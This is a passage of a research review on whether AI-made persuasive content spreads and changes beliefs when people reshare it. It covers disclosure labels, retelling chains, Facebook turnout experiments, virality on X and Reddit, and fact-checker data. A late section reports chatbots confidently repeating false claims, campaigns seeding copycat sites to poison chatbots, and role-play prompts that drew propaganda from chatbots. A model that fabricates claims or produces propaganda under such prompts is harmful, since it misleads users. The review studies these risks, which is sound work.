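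*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers recruited 308 professionals and analysed the answers of 232. The participants read emails in which one employee of an imaginary marketing agency gave advice to another. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. Before and after reading each exchange, participants rated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice. Their ratings rose 7.15 points less when the email carried the tag.

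Participants in the first experiment reported their own opinions, while those in the second predicted what somebody else would do. People may expect others to be put off by AI even if they wouldn't mind it themselves, so the second result is weaker evidence that the tag would protect the person reading it.

The labels also described different authors. Gallegos and colleagues called the AI an expert and used messages with no named writer, so readers had nobody to think less of. The email tag appeared on advice from a colleague, which is closer to a post under a friend's name. A reader might take the tag to mean that the colleague hadn't put in much thought.

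Other research supports this distinction between the person and the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. It also cites a study by Rae in which readers trusted text with and without an AI label equally, but thought the writers of the labelled text were less qualified. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) had 261 people judge writers before and after learning how much AI had helped with the writing. Participants generally found the writers less trustworthy, caring and competent afterwards, with the largest drop for social and personal messages.

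A label may therefore have little effect on a message that persuades through its evidence, and more on one that persuades because readers trust the sender. Even in the email experiment, though, the tag mattered much less than the sender's reliability (about 21 points) or the argument's strength (about 19). Neither experiment measured readers' own beliefs after they saw an AI-written argument posted by a friend, with and without a label.

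People can also doubt a labelled text and still be influenced by it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Half of them saw a version that ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale and made people slightly less interested in the policy, but it did not change their support. This is only modest evidence that labels fail to reduce persuasion, because every participant read some version of the article, so we can't tell whether there was any persuasion for the label to reduce.

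Some results suggest that labelling text as AI-written makes it less persuasive. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which such a label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. That effect would be harmful, since the corrections were meant to help. Gallegos and colleagues found that older people responded less well, by about 3 points, to a message labelled as coming from AI than to the same message labelled as coming from a human expert. Older people are the least likely to use chatbots, so labels might protect some of the people AI can reach mainly through content that others pass on.

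Labels seem to work better on pictures than on text. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and reduced willingness to share the posts by somewhat less. This makes sense, because a photograph persuades by appearing to show that something happened, and a label removes that evidence. But labeling a written argument, such as one about drug prices, doesn't change how good the argument is.

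Readers may respond more to learning a text's purpose than to learning that an AI wrote it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the notice also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide this aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points. Nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to an AI, so the label alone gave them no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the result doesn't settle whether labels help in social media feeds.

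A notice about intent would be hard to attach to content that people pass on. A friend who shares a campaign's argument may sincerely believe it and not know that a campaign was involved. Readers would then correctly see the friend as an honest person with no hidden motive.

### What happens to labels when people copy and repost

A label can only help readers who see it, and many AI images and videos lose their label before reaching readers or never get one. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic files with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Nearly all the files contained hidden marks identifying them as AI-made. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads within a day.

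Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts and found that the platforms had stripped out most of the marks, except those that only Google's and OpenAI's tools can read. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore unintentionally remove the information that the second platform needs to label it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that taking a screenshot also removes the most common type of mark. European Union guidance recommends that a label stay on content when others share it, but according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), this applies to sharing on the same platform.

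Audits of posts already in circulation have found even fewer labels. In a sample of 500 posts, mostly about subjects such as war and elections, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found a visible label on 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it identified. Labelling may be improving. In March 2026, Indicator's *ai labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that Instagram had labelled 15 of 105 test images. In September, Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. But the two tests used different AI tools, and the second was small.

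All these audits covered images and video. Text is harder to label, because copying a chatbot's answer into a post normally copies only the words. Readers then see a label only if the person posting adds one. Software can't reliably make up for missing labels. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) notes that detection tools work only to a limited extent on text that AI has edited rather than written outright. If someone retells the argument in their own words, none of the AI's wording is left to detect.

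Writers also have little reason to disclose that they used AI. Those in the trust game earned more trust with AI's help when readers didn't know about it, and the research on disclosure suggests that admitting it would have made readers trust them less. The people who care most about being honest are the most likely to add a label, and they would lose trust by doing so.

Labelling only some AI content could make the rest more believable. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* cites an experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated posts made nearby unlabelled posts seem more authentic. As platforms get better at labelling videos, readers may assume that anything unlabelled is a person's own work, including a paragraph that a friend had a chatbot write.

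## What survives when people retell a message in their own words

When people pass on a message from memory, most of its facts disappear within a few retellings, but the teller's attitude towards it survives much better. In conversation tests, AI seems to persuade people largely through dense factual detail. Someone who hears about the conversation from a friend would miss most of that detail but still hear what the friend thinks. The evidence on retelling comes from research on news, health risks and voting, because no published experiment seems to have tested it with an AI's arguments.

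### How much detail people leave out

Carlson (2019), in *Through the Grapevine*, used an experiment modelled on the game of telephone to track political information from official reports to news articles, and then to messages that ordinary people wrote about the articles. In a second experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans read either a news article or one of these messages about it. Those who read a message learned significantly less.

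When the writers of messages were knowledgeable and shared their readers' politics, the readers learned the same objective facts as people who had read the news article, but judged those facts differently. A reader can therefore get an accurate account from a well-informed friend and also pick up the friend's opinion.

Carlson's *Modeling political information transmission as a game of telephone* describes an experiment in which the amount of political information fell as people passed it along a chain. WashU's *Through the Grapevine*, a summary of Carlson's later book of the same name, adds that retold news becomes more biased, less accurate and better at getting people to take part in politics.

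Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, recorded conversations in 15 chains of about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six articles about triclosan, a common antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. The researchers then shut down the computer, and the first person discussed triclosan with the second for as long as they liked. The second then talked to the third, and so on.

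Moussaïd and colleagues identified 61 separate pieces of information across all the conversations and tracked each one along its chain. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them. The second person repeated 13, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People in the chain also introduced seven new pieces of information, two of which lasted to the end.

The losses were heaviest in the first two retellings. After that, each piece of information had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also became less alike, even though all started from the same six articles. On average, 53% of what people said in one chain's first conversation was missing from another chain's first conversation, and by the tenth conversation this rose to 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

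If an AI's argument spread the same way, a thousand people who heard it might start many different rumours. Fact-checkers who corrected one version would miss most of the others, and nobody could trace the rumours to the AI by their content.

### The teller's opinion lasts longer

Moussaïd and colleagues also classed each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. Based on the curves they fitted to their data, about 11% of the positive statements were left by the tenth conversation, compared with 24% of the negative ones.

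People adjusted the message towards their own view. Those who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts and add to the alarming ones, while those who were less worried tended to do the reverse. The correlation was fairly weak (0.25), and the researchers measured people's views after the conversations, so the conversations may have influenced those views and account for some of the correlation.

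Listeners seemed to respond to this overall tone. On average, they moved about 45% of the way from their starting opinion to the tone of the message. For example, if someone rated the danger at 40 out of 100 and then heard an account in which 80% of the opinionated sentences were negative, their rating would rise to about 58.

This estimate is probably too high. The participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand, so the researchers used their opinions on chemicals in food and cosmetics as a starting point. The calculation also compares how far people moved from this starting point with how far the message was from it. Because both distances depend on the same starting point, there would be some correlation even if nobody had influenced anybody. The finding that facts disappear is more secure, because it comes directly from the transcripts.

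Moussaïd and colleagues used a computer simulation to study longer chains and groups of people who think alike. In the simulation, each person's opinion moved partway towards the message, and the person then tilted the message towards their own opinion before passing it on. When everyone in the chain was already worried, even a balanced message soon became alarming. After enough retellings, the message matched what the group had believed at the start, and the original no longer affected anyone's opinion.

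This would limit what a persuasive AI could achieve through long chains of conversation. A chatbot might convince one member of a group that a new vaccine is safe, but if the rest of the group distrusts vaccines, the message could sound like a warning by the time it reaches the tenth person. An AI would persuade people more easily if its message matched what the group already thought, because each teller would strengthen it.

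### Talking to people who saw the original

A single retelling can still be persuasive. In *No Need to Watch* (2018), James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain tested whether partisan television news influences people who never watch it. Some participants watched partisan coverage and then discussed it with others who had not. When everyone in the group supported the same party, participants who only joined the discussion changed their opinions at least as much as those who only watched. The effect was weaker when the group included supporters of both parties.

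Partisan channels have small audiences, so the three researchers concluded that earlier studies, which measured only viewers, may have badly underestimated the channels' influence. Critics of conversation tests make the same argument about AI. The experiment supports one part of their argument by showing that a secondhand effect can be as large as a direct one, even though the listeners presumably heard only part of the programme's content.

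The listeners also heard things that were not in the programme. Members of their own party could agree with it, add arguments and answer doubts within a few minutes. By contrast, a chatbot user who brings up an AI's argument at dinner may be the only person there who has heard it. The researchers also arranged the discussions, so the experiment does not show how often viewers would have raised the subject themselves.

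### Close friends and voter turnout

Two very large experiments measured how influence on voting, rather than on beliefs, spreads between friends in daily life. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), Facebook showed about 60 million adults a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. The reminder included a button for announcing that they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 other people saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder.

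The researchers then checked public records to see which users had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with their friends' pictures than among people who saw no reminder. Without the pictures, the reminder had no detectable effect. This is some of the best evidence that familiar people make a message more effective, because the two reminders differed only in the pictures and Facebook chose at random who saw which version.

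Bond and colleagues assigned the reminder at random, so they could also compare the friends of people who had seen it with the friends of people who had not. They defined close friends as the pairs who interacted most on Facebook. Each close friend who received the reminder made a user about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Ordinary friends who received it had no detectable effect on turnout, although ordinary friendships made up 93% of friendships on the site.

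In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found that more of the extra votes came from friends of the people who received the reminder than from the recipients.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in turnout among people sent the reminder (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Rise in a user's chance of voting for each close friend sent it (percentage points) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
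| Average number of close friends | about 10 | about 5 |
| Extra votes from people sent the reminder | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes from their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

(The columns are not strictly comparable. The 2012 experiment used a narrower definition of a close friend, and its figures include people who did not log in that day and so may never have seen the reminder.)

The reminder had a smaller effect on each close friend than on the person who saw it, but people have several close friends, so the total effect on friends was larger. The exact totals are uncertain. In 2010, the researchers found an effect of 0.22 percentage points per close friend, not far above the range of −0.18 to 0.17 that chance alone would usually have produced. The 2012 result is more convincing because the same pattern appeared with more than twice as many voting records.

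Much of this influence may have passed through conversations that Facebook could not see. In 2012, Jones and colleagues separated the reminder from the posts telling users that their friends had voted. Seeing those posts had no significant separate effect on turnout, and no detectable effect on the viewers' close friends. The posts competed with everything else in people's feeds and had no button to press, so a different kind of post might have had more effect. Bond and colleagues also thought it plausible that face-to-face contact explained some of the effect they found.

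The experiments are most relevant to what would happen if an AI urged its users to sign a petition or join a protest, especially if those users' friends already supported the cause. "Have you voted yet?" is a complete message, so it loses nothing when people retell it. Most people also already believe that voting is good, so their friends only have to get them to act. Changing someone's mind about immigration normally takes reasons, which people tend to forget. These figures therefore don't mean that every person an AI persuades will persuade two to five friends.

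### Losing an AI's facts and gaining a friend's trust

Losing facts would weaken an AI's argument, but perhaps less than the conversation tests seem to imply. In the comparison with expert persuaders, when the AI was limited to the debaters' length and speed, it made only a third as many checkable claims but was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, which suggests that it kept about 70% of its effect.

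A person retelling the argument would probably lose more than that. The AI still chose and worded its remaining claims, while someone talking to a colleague might remember three claims and get one wrong. Carlson's results suggest that a knowledgeable person would do better, and a long conversation with an AI might make someone knowledgeable. But if the AI had invented some of its evidence, a person with a good memory would pass on more of the invented evidence.

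The teller's opinion may matter more than the facts they remember. If listeners respond mainly to tone, as the triclosan chains suggest, then an AI's facts could mainly influence the user, who then passes the resulting opinion on to others. The AI's effect on the user's opinion would then help predict its effect on the listeners' opinions, even if none of its evidence survived the retelling.

Most conversations do not turn opponents into supporters. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 after talking with an AI is still against it. They might tell a friend that the AI made a couple of good points, or they might not mention the conversation and just criticise the policy a little less harshly. People whom the AI moves from mild to strong support are more likely to argue for the policy, but their friends may well agree with them already.

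Trust in the friend who retells a message could make up for some of the lost detail. The Facebook experiments suggest that it can for voting, but they don't show how much trust adds to an argument about a disputed fact.

### Experiments since 2025

No experiment published since 2025 appears to have asked people to retell an AI's arguments to others who had not used the AI, and then measured what the listeners believed. In one study that came close, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked with an opinionated chatbot before discussing the subject with other people. The chatbot's stance affected how much agreement and neutrality appeared in the later discussions, while open disagreement stayed fairly rare. This shows that a conversation with an AI can change what people say to each other, but all the participants had talked with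 a chatbot, so the study had no listeners who knew its arguments only secondhand.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which small groups spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. A bot joined some of the groups and raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. This widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew that the bot was an AI. Everyone in those groups could read the bot's messages, so its influence on them was direct. (*Lost Before Translation* (2026) did use long chains of retelling, but AI models did the retelling and people only read the results.)

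The best evidence that people can pass on something they learned from a machine comes from *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 1,155 paid participants played a game in which they earned points by choosing a path through a network. The best strategy, which people rarely think of, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. Only one of the 600 participants in groups without machines discovered it, while a simple learning algorithm found it after a few minutes of training.

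The researchers arranged participants into five generations, each learning by watching and copying a player from the generation before. In 15 of the groups, the first generation included three machine players. Learners saw the players' scores but not whether they were human, and 90% of those who could choose a machine did so. In nine of these 15 groups, people in the last generation still used the machine's strategy, though they had learned only from other people.

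The strategy survived much better than the facts about triclosan, probably because learners could watch it being used, practise it and see that it earned more points. Political arguments aren't scored, so someone who hears two friends describe a tax proposal differently has no quick way to find out who is right, and may believe the friend who sounds more certain.

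## Does AI-made content spread further than other content?

On X, misleading posts made with AI seem to spread somewhat further than other misleading posts. This comparison covers only misleading posts, so it doesn't show whether AI content spreads further than accurate posts or family photos. On Reddit, AI-generated images without misinformation got less attention than ordinary images.

### Misleading posts on X

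X lets users write short corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it under the post only if people with differing views find it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected all 82,076 posts that received a note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. They used an AI model to pick out the notes that described the content as AI-generated, which gave them 6,024 AI-made posts, or 7.3% of the total.

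On average, the AI-made posts had 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the others. But they were also more likely to include a picture or video, which attracts reposts, and almost twice as likely to be about entertainment. They also came from accounts with fewer followers, which should have limited their spread. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how the two groups would compare if they were alike in subject, tone, media type, follower count and several other respects. The AI-made posts still had 12.3% more views, 15.9% more reposts and 19.3% more likes.

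This difference is modest. The average post in the sample had about 1,400 reposts, so a similar AI-made post would have had about 220 more. Video made a much bigger difference. Posts with a video received 46% more reposts than posts without any media.

People who saw AI-made posts may have been only slightly more likely to repost them than other posts. If reposts rose by 15.9% and views by 12.3%, reposts per view rose by only about 3%. Most of the extra reposts would then come from more people seeing the posts. X's ranking system might have favoured them, or early reposts might have brought in new viewers, but these data can't separate the two effects.

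### The virality share

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used a larger set of Community Notes that runs to January 2026 and includes notes that never got enough support for X to display them. The researchers sorted about 66,000 entries about images and 86,000 about videos into three groups: AI-generated, edited, and "miscaptioned", meaning genuine material with a misleading description.

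They then added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. A post counted as viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month, with images and videos ranked separately. The virality share is a group's share of the viral posts divided by its share of all the posts, so a value of 1 means the group's posts go viral at the average rate. For example, if 16% of a month's misleading images were AI-made but 25% of the viral ones were, the virality share of AI-made images would be 25 ÷ 16, or about 1.56.

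| | Share of image entries | Virality share, images | Share of video entries | Virality share, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |

The virality shares are monthly averages, and each month has few viral posts. A typical month had roughly 2,000 image entries, so the top 1% was about 20 posts. About three of these would be AI-generated if AI content did no better than average, and about five with a virality share of 1.56. One or two popular pictures could therefore change a month's figure considerably, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall result because AI-generated content was over-represented in most months. Chrysidis and colleagues also did not adjust for follower counts or subject matter, so part of the advantage may have nothing to do with AI.

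Likes count towards the virality share as much as reposts do, although only a repost deliberately passes the content on. AI-generated posts drew more of their engagement from likes, and less from reposts and replies, than miscaptioned posts did. An AI picture could therefore reach the top 1% largely through likes, so the figure of 1.56 probably overstates how much more people pass on AI-generated content.

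Even with this advantage, only a minority of the viral posts were AI-made. Multiplying the columns in the table suggests that about 55% of the viral images and 73% of the viral videos were genuine but had misleading descriptions. Someone who wants to mislead people about a riot can still find a photograph of an older riot faster than they can generate a good one.

### Images on Reddit

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) covers 5,660 image posts from five Reddit communities, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes. The researchers used one program to flag posts containing misinformation and another to flag AI-generated images. They also grouped related posts into "cascades" to see how often an image reappeared.

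| What the programs detected | Average score (upvotes) | Average comments | Average posts per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 423 | 2.3 |
| AI only | 1,809 | 204 | 5.1 |
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2,433 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 1,282 | 27.0 |

Posts with an AI image but no misinformation scored less than a third as high as posts with neither. Among posts with misinformation, those with AI images also scored lower. The cascades show the reverse, and Chauhan and colleagues conclude that posts combining AI images with misinformation spread furthest.

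The cascade sizes are weaker evidence of spread than they look. Chauhan and colleagues grouped posts into a cascade if they used the same image file, if Reddit recorded them as reposts of one another, or if they looked similar and had the same author. The cascades with both AI content and misinformation averaged 27 posts but only 1.1 communities. One user who kept posting similar images could produce a cascade like that without anyone else passing them on.

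Audience size may also explain the low scores of AI images. Many of the images may have come from r/deepfakes, which probably has a much smaller audience than r/politics, and the averages don't adjust for this.

### Which posts enter the samples

The X studies include a post only if somebody wrote a note on it, which favours posts that were already popular. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied averaged about 2 million views each, while most posts on any platform reach hardly anyone. The 15.9% figure therefore describes how AI-made falsehoods perform once they have an audience, not how likely they are to find one. It would be the same if X also contained ten million AI pictures that nobody looked at.

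Reddit posts could be included in the sample without anyone complaining about them, so it could contain AI images that attracted little notice. This may partly explain why AI content did worse there. But even the posts with neither AI nor misinformation averaged over 6,000 upvotes, so the sample wasn't typical of everyday Reddit posts either.

Users may also flag AI content differently from other content. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos typically went 11.3 hours before their first note, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. If an AI video needs more viewers before one of them recognises it, the AI videos that get notes will be unusually popular, and AI content will seem to spread further than it does. However, once somebody had written a note, users agreed on a verdict for about 36% of AI videos, compared with 30% of miscaptioned ones. This could let less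 popular AI posts into the sample of helpful notes that Drolsbach and colleagues used, which would make AI content seem to spread less than it does. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

### Mistakes in identifying AI

Community Notes depend on ordinary users recognising AI content. In a YouGov poll for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, only 3% said it was very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Note writers can also mistake genuine content for fake. According to Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026), the claim that a genuine video of the actor was fake came from a Community Note.

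Users are most likely to miss the most convincing fakes, which could distort the comparison. An AI model rated the posts that Drolsbach and colleagues had collected and judged 77% of the AI-made ones hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others. AI-made falsehoods may be less believable, or users may mostly spot the obvious ones, so that the convincing ones are missing from the data or counted among the human-made posts.

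Software doesn't reliably identify AI-generated images. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection has also become harder as image generators have improved. One specialised detector caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025.

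The program that Chauhan and colleagues used on Reddit correctly classified 91% of a small set of test images. When most images are real, a program with that accuracy can still wrongly flag many of them as AI-generated. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 images are AI-generated (an invented figure) and the program is 91% accurate with both kinds. It will correctly flag about 45 AI images and wrongly flag about 86 real ones, so roughly two-thirds of the images it flags will be real. The low scores for AI images on Reddit might then partly reflect real pictures that happen to look artificial.

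These studies almost entirely leave out AI-written text that people publish as their own, as did most counts of AI content in the 2024 elections. Only about one in eight of the AI-made posts that Drolsbach and colleagues found had no media attached, and the other two datasets cover only posts with images or video. The results therefore apply far more to resharing AI pictures and videos than to the other ways people pass AI content on.

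Engagement also doesn't show that anyone believed a post. On X, posts that the AI model rated as more believable received fewer likes and views than implausible ones. People share absurd pictures because they are funny and alarming ones to ask whether they are real. Measuring willingness to share or changes in belief requires evidence other than engagement.

### From a maker to resharers

A repost can bring AI-made content to an audience its maker doesn't have. A TikTok account posted AI videos about the future of Western cities, including one called "London in 2050". Digital Journal reports that the British far-right leader Tommy Robinson reposted this video on X in June 2025, where it gained over half a million views. One viewer replied that Europe was "doomed". TikTok has since banned the account.

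The ban could stop the maker from posting more videos on TikTok, but it didn't affect Robinson's copy on X. Full Fact describes a similar outcome for a video in which a dead soldier appears to scold a police officer for arresting people over their words. OpenAI banned the video's original creator from Sora, the OpenAI software that had generated it. It did not ban the people who reshared the video, who didn't need Sora to do so.

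An AI label might also have made little difference to the London video. It shows the city in 2050, so viewers presumably knew that the scenes weren't real footage. If the video influenced them, it did so by making an existing fear more vivid.

People who reshare a video can change how it is described as well as who sees it. On 16 October 2026, somebody posted an AI video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing on a patio on Instagram, with notices saying it was AI-made. Twelve days later, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026), an account on X posted it with the words "this isn't AI" in place of the notices.

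People can also reshare old AI content with a new story. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) concerns an AI clip of an explosion that had been circulating since 2025. In October 2026, people shared it again as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. The clip was both AI-generated and miscaptioned, so a researcher who has to choose one category will leave out part of what happened. It may also have spread more because of interest in the war than because of anything to do with AI.

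### More posts or more popular posts

AI can increase total exposure by increasing the number of items, even if no single item spreads further than before. The clearest case is DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that Wack and colleagues examined. With AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier peak.

That figure counts articles, not readers. If the average readership per article had stayed the same, the site's total readership would also have risen to 2.4 times its former level. But the articles might have competed for the same visitors. If the average had dropped below about 42% of its former level, total readership would have fallen.

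The volume of AI content on X has been rising too. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of notes about AI images and videos often jumped after companies released new tools, such as the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Some of the increase could come from users becoming more alert to AI while the new tools were in the news.

Fact-checkers see a similar trend. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the 2024 elections. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Full Fact's covers what one charity chose to check in one country, while Meta's covers elections in many countries. Fact-checkers may also prefer to check AI fakes because they are new, or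 because they are easier to settle than a misleading statistic about hospital waiting times. Full Fact's figure therefore doesn't show that AI makes a quarter of all misinformation in Britain.

### How harmful the content is

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. They included videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. People across the UK saw them tens of millions of times in total, an average of several hundred thousand views per item, although a few items probably account for most of the views.

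The researchers first asked whether each item gave people a substantially false or misleading idea of something. They decided that 94 did, while the other 18 were wrong only on a narrow point. They then used a model of harm from earlier research at Westminster to judge whether an item could cause or contribute to specific consequences, either by itself or together with similar claims. The consequences fell into eight areas:

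- serious unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse severe enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial losses from scams
- damage to health
- people's dealings with the police and courts
- attitudes to climate policy
- belief in harmful conspiracy theories
- political and social attitudes more generally

By this standard, 46 items had substantial potential for harm, and 66 had little or none. An item could have more than one possible outcome. Most outcomes (39) could have affected all or a large part of society, for example by changing political attitudes. Ten could have affected a particular group, such as Muslims, Jews or police officers.

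Full Fact judged what harm the items could cause, but did not measure whether anyone who saw them rioted, lost money or changed their mind. The 112 items weren't a random sample, so the share with potential for harm (41%) may not hold for AI misinformation in general. The assessment is still a useful correction to view counts, because a silly video and a fake cancer cure with a million views each would look the same in the studies of X.

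### When chatbots repeat what people share

In March 2026, videos spread on social media that seemed to show two rock singers, Dave Mustaine of Megadeth and Dani Filth of Cradle of Filth, criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) describe the videos as fakes made from real footage, but do not say whether the makers used AI. The three journalists work for CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet whose fact-checkers had exposed the videos.

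Months later, the journalists asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan. They asked twice each in Armenian, Russian and English, in separate chats, which gave 24 answers. Eleven of the answers were a confident yes. In Russian, Claude named Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, as the best example. Gemini named a musician and an actress in several answers. The journalists could find no such criticism by any of these three people.

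The chatbots had particular difficulty with the celebrity story. Hovhannisyan and colleagues tested seven false stories about Armenia in the same way, and when asked neutral questions about the other six, the chatbots gave only one wrong answer out of 144.

The fake videos may have caused this, but the test doesn't prove it. A chatbot could have taken the claim from posts and articles about the videos, either in its training data or in a web search. But the examples CivilNet published name other artists, not Mustaine or Filth. Famous people often criticise politicians, so a chatbot with little information about Armenia might also guess that some had criticised the country's leader. Asking the same question about leaders of similar countries where no fake videos had circulated would have helped to separate these explanations.

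Some campaigns now try to influence chatbots, a practice known as "LLM grooming". Hovhannisyan and colleagues cite leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, that describe a plan to create tens of thousands of copycat websites, partly so that chatbots would absorb their content. They also cite an estimate that a pro-Russian network called Pravda publishes over 3 million articles a year. Even if almost no one reads or reposts these articles, their claims could still reach people through chatbots. Studies of how content spreads on social media would miss this exposure.

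People can also get chatbots to produce such material on request. When the journalists told the chatbots to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for one of the seven stories, 53.3% of the answers were direct propaganda, compared with 7.2% of the answers to neutral questions. Someone could post the result under their own name, and other chatbots might later draw on the post.

A published correction doesn't reliably end this cycle. The Armenian videos had already been exposed as fakes when the chatbots gave their wrong answers. In Britain, Full Fact (2026) got false information about fake content from several chatbots, both before and after publishing its own fact checks. A reader who doubts a friend's post and asks a chatbot about it may therefore get the same false claim and mistake it for independent confirmation.

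## Does seeing reshared content change beliefs?

Reshared posts seem to change what people know about recent events, but the main experiment on them detected no effect on political opinions. That experiment took place in 2020, before generative AI was widely available. Researchers have since tested AI messages in small online networks and automated awards on Reddit. Neither experiment measured the beliefs of people who saw AI output that someone else had passed on.

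### Removing reshares from Facebook

In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some US users' Facebook feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They chose these users at random from people who had agreed to take part. The other participants kept their normal feeds, in which about 25% of posts were reshares, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* The researchers invited both groups to complete five surveys.

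Facebook's owner, Meta, was a partner in the research. It could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor the findings, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the project's outside assessor, Michael Wagner, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but still called the studies rigorous.

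Without reshares, political news in people's feeds fell by more than half. Other changes were smaller:

| Share of what participants saw | Normal feed | Feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Politically moderate sources | 22.6% | 26.2% |
| Untrustworthy sources (of any politics) | 2.6% | about 1.8% |

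The people who saw no reshares ended up knowing less about recent news. Iyer notes that this was clear among the participants, but less certain once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook users overall. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Guess explains that reshares carry some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources, so on balance they leave people better informed. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes an experiment that improved people's feeds instead of removing things from them, and its results support the same conclusion.

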